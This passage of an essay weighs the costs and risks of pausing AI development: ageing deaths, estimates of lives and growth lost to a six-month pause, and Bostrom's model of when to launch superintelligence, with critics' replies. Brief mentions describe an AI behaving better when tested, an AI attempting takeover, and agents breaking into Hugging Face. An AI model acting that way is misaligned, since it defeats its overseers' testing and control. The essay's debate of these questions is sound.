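Some of the people most afraid of AI share Bostrom's view of a permanent ban. Mowshowitz's *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in 2022 that its leaders thought never building AGI "would be the worst catastrophe in history". Bensinger disagreed with Bostrom about the odds, because he thought society far more likely to do too little than too much. Mowshowitz put the chance of an indefinite halt between 1% and 10%, provided that AGI is not too hard to build and civilisation survives the next few decades. He would accept a risk of extinction above 2%, but far below 50%, rather than never have AGI. He and Aaronson therefore agree that never building AGI would be a loss, but disagree about how much risk to accept to avoid it.

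Yudkowsky does not want humanity to remain as it is, either. He told the January audience that he had "some hope" for making people more intelligent, because many humans start out friendly and others can tell whether they stay that way. He was also fairly receptive to Sandberg's preferred route of copying human brains into software. He suggested that a hundred extremely cautious copies could modify one among them, watch what happened, and gradually become more intelligent. It is unknown whether these routes would take decades or centuries, and people would go on dying in the meantime, but they could still lead to superintelligence if today's methods were banned.

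Developments since 2023 give little support to the fear that a pause would become permanent. No pause followed the letter, and laboratories kept training far more capable models even as public concern grew. The fear is still a good reason to give any pause an expiry date, so that it lapses unless its supporters can justify an extension. Max More's rule on reviewing restrictions also supports this.

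### Causing deaths and allowing them

Many people believe it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. On this view, a laboratory that releases a lethal AI does a greater wrong than one that withholds a lifesaving system, even if the same number of people die. More's rule of symmetrical treatment for natural and technological risks does not allow for this difference.

Even those who distinguish causing deaths from allowing them cannot simply say that a pause only allows deaths. A laboratory that decides not to train a model fails to save the people it might have helped, but a government that forbids the training stops someone else from saving them. Similarly, a person who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns has done more than let the swimmer die. The institute's voluntary pause therefore differs morally from the government moratorium it wanted as a fallback. But it would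 be right to hold back a lifeguard who was about to drive a motorboat through a crowd of other swimmers, so whether a moratorium wrongs the people it keeps waiting depends largely on how dangerous AI development is to everyone else.

Consent strengthens the distinction. Nobody imposes ageing on anyone, while AI companies expose eight billion people to a risk that very few have agreed to take. Häggström wants democratic consent rather than agreement from every individual, which would give each person a veto and halt technological progress. The same standard would apply to a long moratorium, since patients who might have benefited from AI have not agreed to wait either. Häggström cites polls suggesting that a silent majority in the West wants to slow the race to superintelligence, but he says that democratic consent would need elections fought on AI risk and voters who understood it, and that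 neither exists yet.

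## What a six-month delay costs in medicine, lifespan and growth

Anyone who applies More's principle to the pause has to estimate the benefits people would lose by choosing it. Goertzel cited 130,000 deaths a day from age-related disease, and Kurzweil cited benefits in medicine, education and renewable energy, but neither calculated how much a pause would forfeit. Goertzel said only that even a slightly superhuman AGI could "put a very major dent in this problem". The strength of the objection depends on how large a fraction of these benefits would have been lost in a six-month pause.

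### How many people die of ageing

Goertzel's figure of 130,000 a day is a little high but about the right size. The United Nations estimates that 62 million people died in 2024, or 170,000 a day, so his figure would be about three quarters of all deaths. There is no official count of deaths from ageing, because doctors usually certify a particular disease as the cause. The nearest substitute is the World Health Organization's count of deaths from noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, which was 43 million in 2021, or about 118,000 a day. That count includes some people who died young and leaves out old people who died of pneumonia or after a fall.

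Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, uses a figure of around 100,000 deaths a day and says that age-related diseases cause 70% of all deaths. These figures do not quite match, since 70% of 170,000 total daily deaths is 119,000, but the difference hardly matters here because the other quantities in the calculation are far less certain.

### From daily deaths to the cost of a pause

At 130,000 a day, about 23.7 million people die of age-related disease in six months. This is a ceiling. It would be the cost of the pause only if the pause delayed every treatment by the full six months and the treatments would have prevented every one of those deaths. A more realistic figure needs two more numbers. One is the pass-through, the fraction of the pause that becomes a delay in treatment. The other is the share of the deaths that AI-derived treatments would prevent once patients had them.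 The cost in lives is then

130,000 × 182.5 days × pass-through × share.

The percentages below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Share of deaths prevented | Pass-through 10% | Pass-through 50% | Pass-through 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24,000 | 119,000 | 237,000 |
| 10% | 237,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
| 100% | 2.4 million | 11.9 million | 23.7 million |

If half of the six-month delay reached patients and AI would prevent a tenth of the deaths, the pause would lead to about 1.2 million deaths. If those shares were 10% and 1%, it would lead to about 24,000. Even that is a great many people, but it would be wrong to quote 23.7 million as the pause's death toll.

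These deaths would happen after the pause. Suppose AI-derived treatments would save one million lives in their first year, two million in their second, and three million in every later year. If they arrive six months late, 500,000 people who would otherwise have lived die in the first half of each of the first three years. The total is 1.5 million deaths, half the number of lives the treatments would eventually save each year. The total would be the same whether the first year was 2027 or 2045, as long as the treatments were equally effective.

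The number of lives saved is also an incomplete measure, because preventing a death only postpones it. A treatment that gives 1.2 million people ten more years adds 12 million years of life, while one that gives them six more months adds 600,000. Transhumanists who expect a cure for ageing are thinking of centuries of extra life, which is one reason the daily death toll matters so much to them. Somebody who expects better cancer drugs would accept the same toll but conclude that much less is at stake.

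### How much of the pause would reach patients

Goertzel's example of the good that language models can do was a news story in which ChatGPT correctly diagnosed a sick dog after a vet had failed to. ChatGPT was already on the market and would have stayed there during the pause. Laboratories could also have kept training smaller models, including specialised ones for chemistry and biology. The pause would have delayed only the benefits that neither existing models nor these smaller ones could provide.

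Goertzel's own argument implies that the pause would do little to delay the benefit he cared about most, which was fewer deaths from ageing. He expected AGI to bring that benefit, but if language models cannot become AGI, pausing them need not delay it. He thought progress might even speed up if the people working on GPT-5 moved to other kinds of AGI research, in which case the pause would save lives. He allowed that GPT-5 might make a better component for a larger AGI system than GPT-4, and that pausing it could cause some delay. But if he was right about language models, the 130,000 deaths a day are mainly an argument against stopping AGI research as a whole.

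A six-month pause can delay treatments by six months even though clinical trials take years whatever AI model is used. If a laboratory finds a drug six months late and then spends eight years testing it, patients get it six months late. The delay to patients is shorter only if something other than discovery is holding treatments up. Suppose hospitals can test ten new drugs a year and have thirty waiting. If no new candidates arrive for six months, the hospitals go on testing the ones they have, and patients lose out only if the missing candidates would have been better.

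Laboratories might also make up lost time. Chips improve and engineers keep working during a pause, so the first training run afterwards could be larger than the one it replaced. But the pass-through can exceed 100% if a halt scatters research teams or frightens away investors. Max More thought the halt to gene therapy research had this kind of lasting effect.

### Two drugs that AI helped to find

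Trial results from 2025 give some idea of what AI had contributed to medicine by then. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to choose biological targets and design molecules, developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a randomised, double-blind trial in China, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The researchers mainly tested safety and found similar rates of side effects in all groups. They also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the 17 on placebo.

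That is encouraging, since this measure normally declines with the disease. But the groups were small and the 95% confidence intervals were wide, running from a gain of 11 to 186 millilitres at the highest dose and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 on placebo. Only a larger and longer trial could show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

Recursion, another company that relies on AI, was less successful with REC-994, a drug for malformed clusters of blood vessels in the brain. In a trial of 62 patients, the drug appeared safe, and scans after a year showed possible shrinkage of lesions at the higher dose. Longer follow-up did not confirm the shrinkage, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

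Two trials cannot establish what share of deaths AI might prevent, and neither was designed to measure survival. They are better evidence of how much a delay in AI development would delay new treatments. Insilico had chosen its molecule by early 2021, two years before the pause letter, using specialised software that the pause would not have affected. Four years later the drug had reached only the middle stage of testing, because giving it to people and waiting for results was slow.

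*AI anxiety*, an early 2026 article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, applies the same reasoning to the whole economy, citing the economist Charles Jones. When a result depends on many steps, the slowest one sets the pace. Suppose a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test and approve. An AI that found molecules instantly would save only two of those ten years. Max More would answer that part of the eight years is due to regulators' choices, and that the remedy is to approve drugs faster as well. He may be right, but regulators could speed up approvals with or without a pause in AI training.

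A much more capable AI might shorten the testing too, by predicting which drugs will fail or simulating their effects on the body. Goertzel was counting on this benefit. The 2025 trials are not evidence against it, because they tested drugs that earlier, weaker systems had produced.

### Two estimates of growth

The benefits in Kurzweil's other two examples, education and renewable energy, are hard to measure in lives. Some of the loss from a delay would be permanent, since a pupil who leaves school before a better tutoring program arrives misses those lessons. Economists usually measure such benefits, very imperfectly, as growth in output. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, Kurzweil was reluctant to turn his ideas into growth forecasts in *The Singularity Is Near*. He had gone further in a 2001 essay, where he wrote that the economy "wants" to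 grow faster than the 3.5% a year that policymakers then regarded as its speed limit.

In a low estimate from September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that generative AI would add at most about 0.2 percentage points to annual US productivity growth, with the peak in 2032. The group projected that output in 2035 would be 1.5% higher than without AI.

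The high figure comes from "AI 2040", a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the earlier, gloomier forecast "AI 2027". According to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, real output in the scenario grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. This account is second-hand, from a critic who finds the economics absurd, and the scenario is not a forecast. The figure is useful here because it is so far from the other one.

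A simple estimate of the cost to growth assumes a world economy of $100 trillion a year that would grow by 3% without AI, and that AI's effect on growth begins six months late.

- In the low case, growth would be 3.2% with AI. After six months of delay, output is about $100 billion a year lower than it would have been, or roughly $12 for each person alive.
- In the high case, growth would be 50% with AI. After six months, output is about $21 trillion a year lower, a loss of 17%.

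The second loss is more than 200 times the first. Both figures assume that the whole pause becomes a delay in growth. If only 10% of it did, the losses would shrink to about $10 billion and $1.9 trillion. As with the treatments, the loss continues until the delayed economy catches up, so the total can be far larger than the first year's loss. If AI's contribution levelled off at 1.5% of output, the level projected for 2035, a six-month delay would eventually cost 0.75% of one year's output, or about $750 billion.

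The high scenario is awkward to use against a pause, because the preferred plan in it is a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. So some of the people who imagine the fastest growth think it would happen while governments were holding back the most powerful systems. A pause at the level of GPT-4 could still reduce growth, because growth of 50% would require AI well beyond GPT-4. This suggests that the effect of a halt on growth depends heavily on where the limit is.

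By August 2025 the record was closer to the low estimate. In a comment on More's essay about the Singularity, a reader pointed out that US productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020. Someone who appears to be More replied, agreeing that there is no trend towards faster growth and adding that AI may change this but that "so far we have seen no sign". The same person noted that many enthusiasts expect a sudden break from the trend, which past data could neither confirm nor rule out.

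### Medicine without AGI

A supporter of a pause can accept that AI will bring great benefits but deny that those benefits require the systems a pause would halt. Anthony Aguirre makes the fullest case for this view in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, presents the essay as his own opinion, compatible with the institute's position but not a statement of it.

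Aguirre defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy (it acts independently), generality (it can do many kinds of task) and intelligence (it does them well). AI with one or two of these properties at a high level can be very useful, and people can still control it. The danger comes from having all three at or above the level of the best humans. Aguirre therefore wants governments to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence through limits on the computation used to train and run AI, strict liability for the most dangerous combinations, and rules that become tougher as the risk rises. Developers would instead build "Tool AI", which he thinks could revolutionise medicine and speed up scientific discovery. Society might choose to build more powerful systems later, once it understood how to do so safely.

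Rentosertib supports his argument, since Insilico found it with specialised tools. The slow adoption of AI that was already on sale supports it too. Early in 2026, nearly three years after the letter, fewer than one in five business establishments in the United States had adopted AI, according to Faster, Please! Doctors and researchers would still have had plenty to learn about GPT-4 during a six-month pause.

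The objectors have a good answer if the halt lasts, because in research the three properties are most useful together. A system that could read across chemistry, genetics and statistics, run its own experiments for weeks and outdo the experts would probably find treatments faster than a set of narrow tools that need a person to approve each step. Astra's mathematical results offer some support for this, since it is a general model that worked alone for many hours. Mathematics is an easy case because software can check a proof at once, which nobody can do for a cure for ageing. Still, the results make it harder to assume that research would lose nothing by relying on narrow tools.

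Unless officials make exceptions, a limit on computation also restricts a very large model of human biology as much as a very large chatbot. The worst diseases may be the ones that narrow tools cannot solve. Aguirre replies that people can combine tools into sophisticated systems that remain under human oversight. Nobody knows how much slower such systems would be, and the harm from closing the gates for decades depends on that difference. A six-month pause would matter much only if the difference were enormous.

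### Wood's mice

Wood has often heard comparisons like Bach's between the risk of AI and the certainty of ageing, and he thinks despair about ageing makes people tolerate reckless AI development. He proposes a third option: treating ageing with biotechnology and existing AI. If that began to work, he argues, people would feel less pressure to hurry. He also supports selective pauses and AI regulation, and doesn't intend ageing research to replace them.

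He proposes funding experiments at the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, where he is part-time executive director, so he has a stake in the argument. The experiments use ordinary 18-month-old mice, which live to 30 months on average. The goal is to increase their average remaining life from 12 months to at least 24. The human equivalent would be to treat people at 50 and have them live to 110 instead of 80.

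The treatments repair damage after it has built up, for example by clearing old cells that have stopped dividing or partly resetting cells to a younger state. Wood thinks this is easier than preventing the damage, which would mean altering a metabolism that nobody fully understands. A first project, from 2023 to 2025, combined four treatments. Their benefits added up but fell short of the goal. A second project, now in a pilot phase, will combine eight.

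On his account, the field's main obstacle is missing data rather than weak AI. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over five decades. No comparable record exists of what happens when an animal receives many repair treatments at once. If this is right, the pass-through for ageing research is low, because a better model cannot learn from experiments that nobody has done or shorten the time a mouse takes to age.

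The objectors can reply, as Wood anticipates, that decades of such work have produced almost nothing of practical use. Eating less, an approach scientists have known about since the 1930s, remains the best way to extend the lives of normal middle-aged mice, and nobody this century has reached 120. Better AI might also help with the experiments he wants. Eight treatments allow 255 combinations, before anyone varies the doses or the timing. No laboratory can try them all, but a model that picked out the promising ones could save years.

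They can also point to Wood's timetable. He hopes for success in mice by the end of 2030, probably in a third project. In his illustrative scenario, by 2035 affordable treatments would make people with a biological age of 60 or more at least five years younger biologically. At Goertzel's rate, more than 400 million people would die of age-related disease in the meantime. A superintelligence that delivered treatments even two years sooner, without first causing a catastrophe, would save many of them.

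Yet the same scenario gives the objectors a previously missing reason to think that the share of preventable deaths could be large. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. If treatment gave people the risk of someone five years younger, their death rate at each age would fall by about 35%. That assumes the tests of biological age track the risk of death after treatment, which no one has yet shown.

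### More's brakes

More has since made an argument in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, that is in tension with high estimates of the harm a pause would do. He published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" on 22 June 2025, as the first essay in a series, and "The Non-Singular Singularity" two months later. He expects AI to bring a surge of progress instead of a sudden break with the past. Companies have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, and their staff may resist. A shared customer database, for example, works only if salespeople trust one another enough to give up their leads. Regulations differ between countries, and many people distrust new machines. He also doubts that human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence, because faster thinking does not by itself produce better ideas about how intelligence works.

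More has held much the same view since the late 1990s, when he argued that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Faster, Please! independently reaches a similar conclusion, noting that factory owners took decades to redesign their plants around electricity, and that early spending on a new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. People who become richer may also choose to work less, so their lives improve while output grows only modestly.

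If these brakes are strong, getting a better model six months earlier is worth less, because the benefits will depend mainly on how fast hospitals, regulators and companies change, and they can keep changing during a pause. This is hard to reconcile with More's claim at the January 2026 debate that AGI could save everyone now living from death by ageing. The stronger the brakes, the fewer of those people AGI could save, however soon someone built it.

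He could reply that slow adoption is a reason to start early. Managers could not learn how to arrange a factory around electric motors until they had some motors, and if learning to use an AI system takes twenty years, a six-month delay in its release still delays the whole process by six months. This reply works only for changes that require the new model, because people can start improving hospital records, speeding up trials and training staff with the AI they already have.

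Friction would also reduce the danger, which is the main point More uses it to make. An AI trying to take over the world would run into slow factories and uncooperative people too. But friction doesn't slow good and bad uses equally. A new drug needs trials, approval, doctors willing to prescribe it and someone to pay for it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed no one's permission, and neither would a person who used AI to design a pathogen, although he would still have to make it. For dangers of this kind, friction reduces the benefits lost to a pause more than it reduces the risk.

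Max More can still consistently oppose a pause by arguing that six months of AI progress would bring little benefit and little danger, so restricting it would be disproportionate. That position is respectable, but if he takes it, he can hardly cite the 130,000 deaths a day as a reason not to pause.

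## How long a delay is worth its cost in lives

Whether a delay is worth the lives lost during it depends on how much safer AI would become in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes both in one calculation. He does not mention the proactionary principle, but he satisfies its rule on comprehensiveness by counting the deaths a delay would allow as well as those a launch might cause.

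Bostrom limits his working paper in two ways, both reflected in its subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people alive today, and leaves for later the impersonal view, which also counts future people who may or may not come to exist. He also sets aside "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation. He warns that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

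### Surgery or Russian roulette

Several people who fear superintelligence, including Russell, have compared building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading because it assumes there is a safe alternative. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass. Without the operation, the patient's chance of dying on any given day is small, but the risk adds up over time. The operation might kill him at once or give him many more years in better health. Whether and when the patient should have it depends on how much risk he can bear, how good his life would be afterwards and whether a better surgeon is on the way.

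This comparison improves on roulette by including the harm of waiting, but it omits two features of the real choice. A laboratory would be deciding for everyone, while a heart patient decides only about his own body. A failed launch might also leave no survivors, whereas a patient who dies in surgery usually leaves a family behind.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He assumes people alive now have 40 years left on average, roughly a life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of just over 30. If superintelligence cured ageing, their death rate might stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate they would live about another 1,400 years on average.

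If a launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

Here m₀ is the background hazard, the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch. With constant hazards, life expectancy is 1 divided by the hazard, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give an m₀ of 1/40 and an m₁ of 1/1,400. The weights q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. If years after the launch were twice as good as years before it, the limit would rise from 97% to almost 99%.

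The 97% limit depends on superintelligence coming close to curing ageing. If it added only 20 years of life, making 60 in all, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. For ten extra years the limit would be 20%, and for six extra months about 1.2%.

Bostrom told The a16z Show that a lifespan of 1,200 to 1,400 years might be "a quite conservative lower bound", according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*. The article notes that neither he nor his paper offers clinical evidence that people could live that long. He only estimates how long they would live if their risk of dying stopped rising with age.

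### How long to wait

Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. Suppose a launch today would have a probability P₀ of killing everyone, and safety work lowers this risk at a continuous rate *k*, so that after *t* years it is P₀e^(−kt). Life expectancy for people alive now is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P₀e^(−kt))/m₁.

The first term is the average number of years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

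Waiting a little longer lowers the risk of a failed launch, but people who might have benefited from a successful one die in the meantime. Life expectancy peaks when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

Appendix A of the paper restates this result as a date, t* = (1/k) ln[P₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]. If the risk is already below the target, the best date is today. The figures below are calculated from Bostrom's formulas, not taken from his tables.

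If *k* is 0.1, the target is about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, safety researchers would need about nine and a half years to reach it. That wait would raise life expectancy from 700 years to about 900, even though a fifth of the people alive today would, in the model, die before the launch. If the risk started at 10%, it would already be below the target, and any wait would lower life expectancy. From that starting point, waiting would raise life expectancy only if *k* were above 0.22, a cut in risk of about 20% a year.

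The best wait for other starting points, using the yearly fall in risk instead of the continuous rate, is:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

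Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and progress is slow but still worth having. When researchers make quick progress, they soon finish most of the work, and there is little to gain by waiting if they make almost none. With no progress at all, launching immediately maximises life expectancy in the model even at a 95% risk, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 70 years, compared with 40 for never launching. Few people would accept that risk, which is a reason to doubt that life expectancy alone is the right thing to maximise.

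The length of life after a launch has little effect on the target unless the gain is small. If people lived a million years, the target at *k* = 0.1 would rise only from 19% to 20%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the target would be about 7%, and a starting risk of 50% would justify waiting 20 years.

### The death rate in the model

Bostrom makes waiting look deadlier than it is by assuming, for simplicity, a constant background hazard of 1/40 per year. At that rate, about 2.5% of people would die every year, or 200 million out of eight billion. The true number is about 62 million, or a little under 0.8%. People can still have 40 years left on average at this lower rate because most of them are young and will die decades from now. A constant hazard counts many of those later deaths as happening during the delay.

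This affects the answer because everyone who survives until a successful launch gains the same 1,400 years, so the best date depends on how many people die during the wait and hardly at all on how long they would otherwise have lived. With today's death rate and *k* still at 0.1, the target risk falls from 19% to about 6.5%. The best wait becomes about 20 years if the risk starts at 50%, and about four years if it starts at 10%, where the original model recommended no wait. The 20-year figure is somewhat too long because people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait from a 50% risk is between nine and 20 years.

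The model also leaves out children born during the wait. More than a billion would be born in ten years, and a failed launch would kill them too. Including them would favour waiting longer, because few of them would die before a later and safer launch.

By the same arithmetic, if the starting risk is 10%, a six-month delay raises life expectancy in Bostrom's model if it lowers the risk to about 8.9%. At today's death rate, lowering it to 9.7% is enough. Both figures assume that the pause delays superintelligence by the full six months. Nobody knows whether half a year without models larger than GPT-4 would have reduced the eventual risk by 0.3 percentage points, but supporters of the pause can justify it with a much smaller benefit than the 97% figure suggests.

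### Impatience, better lives and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching falls to 44%, from 97% when distant years are valued as highly as next year.

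Discounting has less effect on the best date. It favours delay when superintelligence only makes life longer. In the earlier example, with *k* at 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, it lengthens the wait from nine and a half years to nearly twelve. But discounting can favour speed when superintelligence also makes life better, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. If life after the launch is twice as good, the wait in the example falls to just under seven years.

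The prospect of better lives after the launch shortens the best wait, but only up to a point. In this example, people should still wait more than three years even if life after the launch were a million times better. The better that life would be, the more it matters both that people live to see the launch and that the launch succeeds.

Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. He uses a middle estimate from health economics, which makes the value of a life of *x* discounted years proportional to x^0.74. On that scale, a life of 1,400 years is only about 14 times as valuable as one of 40 years, though it is 35 times as long. Without discounting, this adjustment lowers the launch-or-never limit only from 97% to 93%. In the example with discounting and doubled quality of life, it lengthens the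 best wait from nearly seven years to about eight and a half.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far *k* has been constant, but Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once an AGI exists. Researchers can then test the actual system, put it in controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them, rather than study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then diminishing returns.

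Suppose a finished AGI carries a 20% risk, and safety work would cut that risk at a rate of 70% a year for three months, 25% a year for the next twelve, and 5% a year after that. The risk falls to about 15% after three months and to 11% after 15 months. With Bostrom's background hazard and no discounting, both periods are worth waiting for. Once progress slows to 5% a year, further delay is worthwhile only if the risk is above 32%. It is already far below that, so the best pause is 15 months.

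This reasoning underlies his slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it widely. In some of his scenarios, people should even speed up the first stage. His tables include a case where AGI would arrive after five years by default, but the recommended launch is after 1.3 years. Anyone who follows this advice would think the 2023 letter asked for a pause too early, since GPT-4 was far from an AGI.

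The advice depends on the late burst of safety progress, which is only a plausible guess. It also requires developers to stop when the commercial and military rewards of continuing are greatest. Bostrom acknowledges that competition limits the scope for such a pause, since the leading laboratories are only months apart. A developer that hurried to AGI and then could not stop would face the danger of speed without the safety gains meant to justify it.

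In one of Bostrom's models, test results determine how long the pause lasts. At the start of the second stage, the system's risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A test run immediately would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20% if the system passed, and raise it to about 80% if it failed. Bostrom finds that it is best to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure and the system does not behave better when tested, as Häggström fears it might.

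The best length for a pause also depends on conditions outside the laboratory. If nearly finished AGI makes wars or biological attacks more likely, waiting becomes more dangerous and the best pause becomes shorter. Medical progress lengthens it. Bostrom imagines that, within five years, ordinary medicine reduces age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch and face less risk of death than they would in ten years at today's rate. If Wood's experiments on mice led to treatments for people, they would therefore save lives and also give humanity more time to make AI safe.

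### Priority for the worst off

People differ in how much they would lose by waiting. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to anyone's life. A person with 60 years left should accept at most a 25% risk of death to gain those years, while a person with five years left should accept up to 80%. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable.

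The best delay is shorter under prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that the younger populations of poor countries are not a reason to wait, because lives there are so much shorter that people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

The argument depends on who counts as badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, an 80-year-old has already had a full life, so a child's claim is stronger. Bostrom concedes that this view would make the best delay significantly longer. He rejects it because extra years have limited appeal in old age mainly when people are ill, lonely or in pain, and superintelligence might end those conditions. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

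His reply is persuasive about the value of extra years to old people, but it does not show that they may impose a risk on the young to gain those years. Bostrom notes that an old person may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake. He thinks young people's wish for their parents and grandparents to live roughly offsets this, but it would not do so for people who care most about their descendants.

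### Pauses that do harm

Nobody controls the launch date, although the models assume that someone can choose it. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, development might move to secret projects or less careful countries. An exemption for national security might shift the work from companies to armies. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively when it ended, leaving people less time to adapt than under steady progress.

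Two of Bostrom's points apply to the 2023 letter. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. If people ignore a warning and no catastrophe follows, they may not believe the next one. Laboratories did ignore the letter's request, but public concern about AI grew afterwards, so the letter does not seem to have discredited later warnings. He gives no probabilities for these harms, and he accepts that even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research.

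He thinks the least dangerous kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead taking extra precautions. It needs no new authority, and it ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it brings more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and permanence. A strictly enforced international ban would prevent work from moving abroad, but if it lasted too long, work could not continue anywhere. He sees some promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

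He has developed his worry about permanence since his 2023 remarks on a "permafrost", and now describes how a temporary pause could go on forever without anyone choosing that. A swimmer who has decided to enter cold water may keep putting it off for another minute. Similarly, officials might postpone a launch each time the date arrived, especially if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to benefit from waiting.

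A commenter on LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, suspected that the model itself would cause this, because the recommended delay would be another three years every time someone ran it. But if safety work continued, the risk would be lower after one year and the recommended delay would be two years. The danger comes from people abandoning the plan, which is another reason to write an end date into any pause.

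### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is angry about Bostrom's paper, partly because he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced his own views on AI. He accuses Bostrom of encouraging haste while leaving himself an excuse, since Bostrom can answer any objection by saying he was only working out what the person-affecting view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, particularly if a catastrophe might prevent a second paper from appearing.

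The charge is partly fair. Bostrom states the limits of his analysis clearly at the beginning and end, but he presents the surgery comparison as the appropriate one without repeating that it covers only people alive today. Some readers have taken the 97% figure further than the model allows. Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026) told Brazilian readers that, by the study's logic, building superintelligence would be mathematically justifiable even if it destroyed humanity in 96 cases out of 100, but it also explained that Bostrom was considering only existing people and was not recommending an immediate launch.

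Häggström's second objection is that the paper measures how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what they want. He thinks ordinary people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people who refuse in the abstract might answer differently if they were dying. But some people want their children to outlive them, or want the world to remain one they understand, and a calculation of life expectancy gives these wishes no weight.

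Häggström's third objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström now wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery comparison supports his objection, since a surgeon who thinks an operation is in a patient's interest must still get the patient's consent.

Bostrom answered similar criticism on LessWrong. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. It might be one part of a more complicated ethical view, and philosophers often study one part at a time. This is a good defence of writing the paper, but it also means nobody should cite the results as Bostrom's complete judgement about when to build superintelligence.

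Another commenter cited a footnote in which Bostrom lets his probability of doom mean the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. Under that reading, the simple model scores a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares about the future should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

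Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery would leave its winners and losers very unequal. His point about the model is correct. His distinction between killing and allowing progress is weaker, because a laboratory that launches a system with a known chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress.

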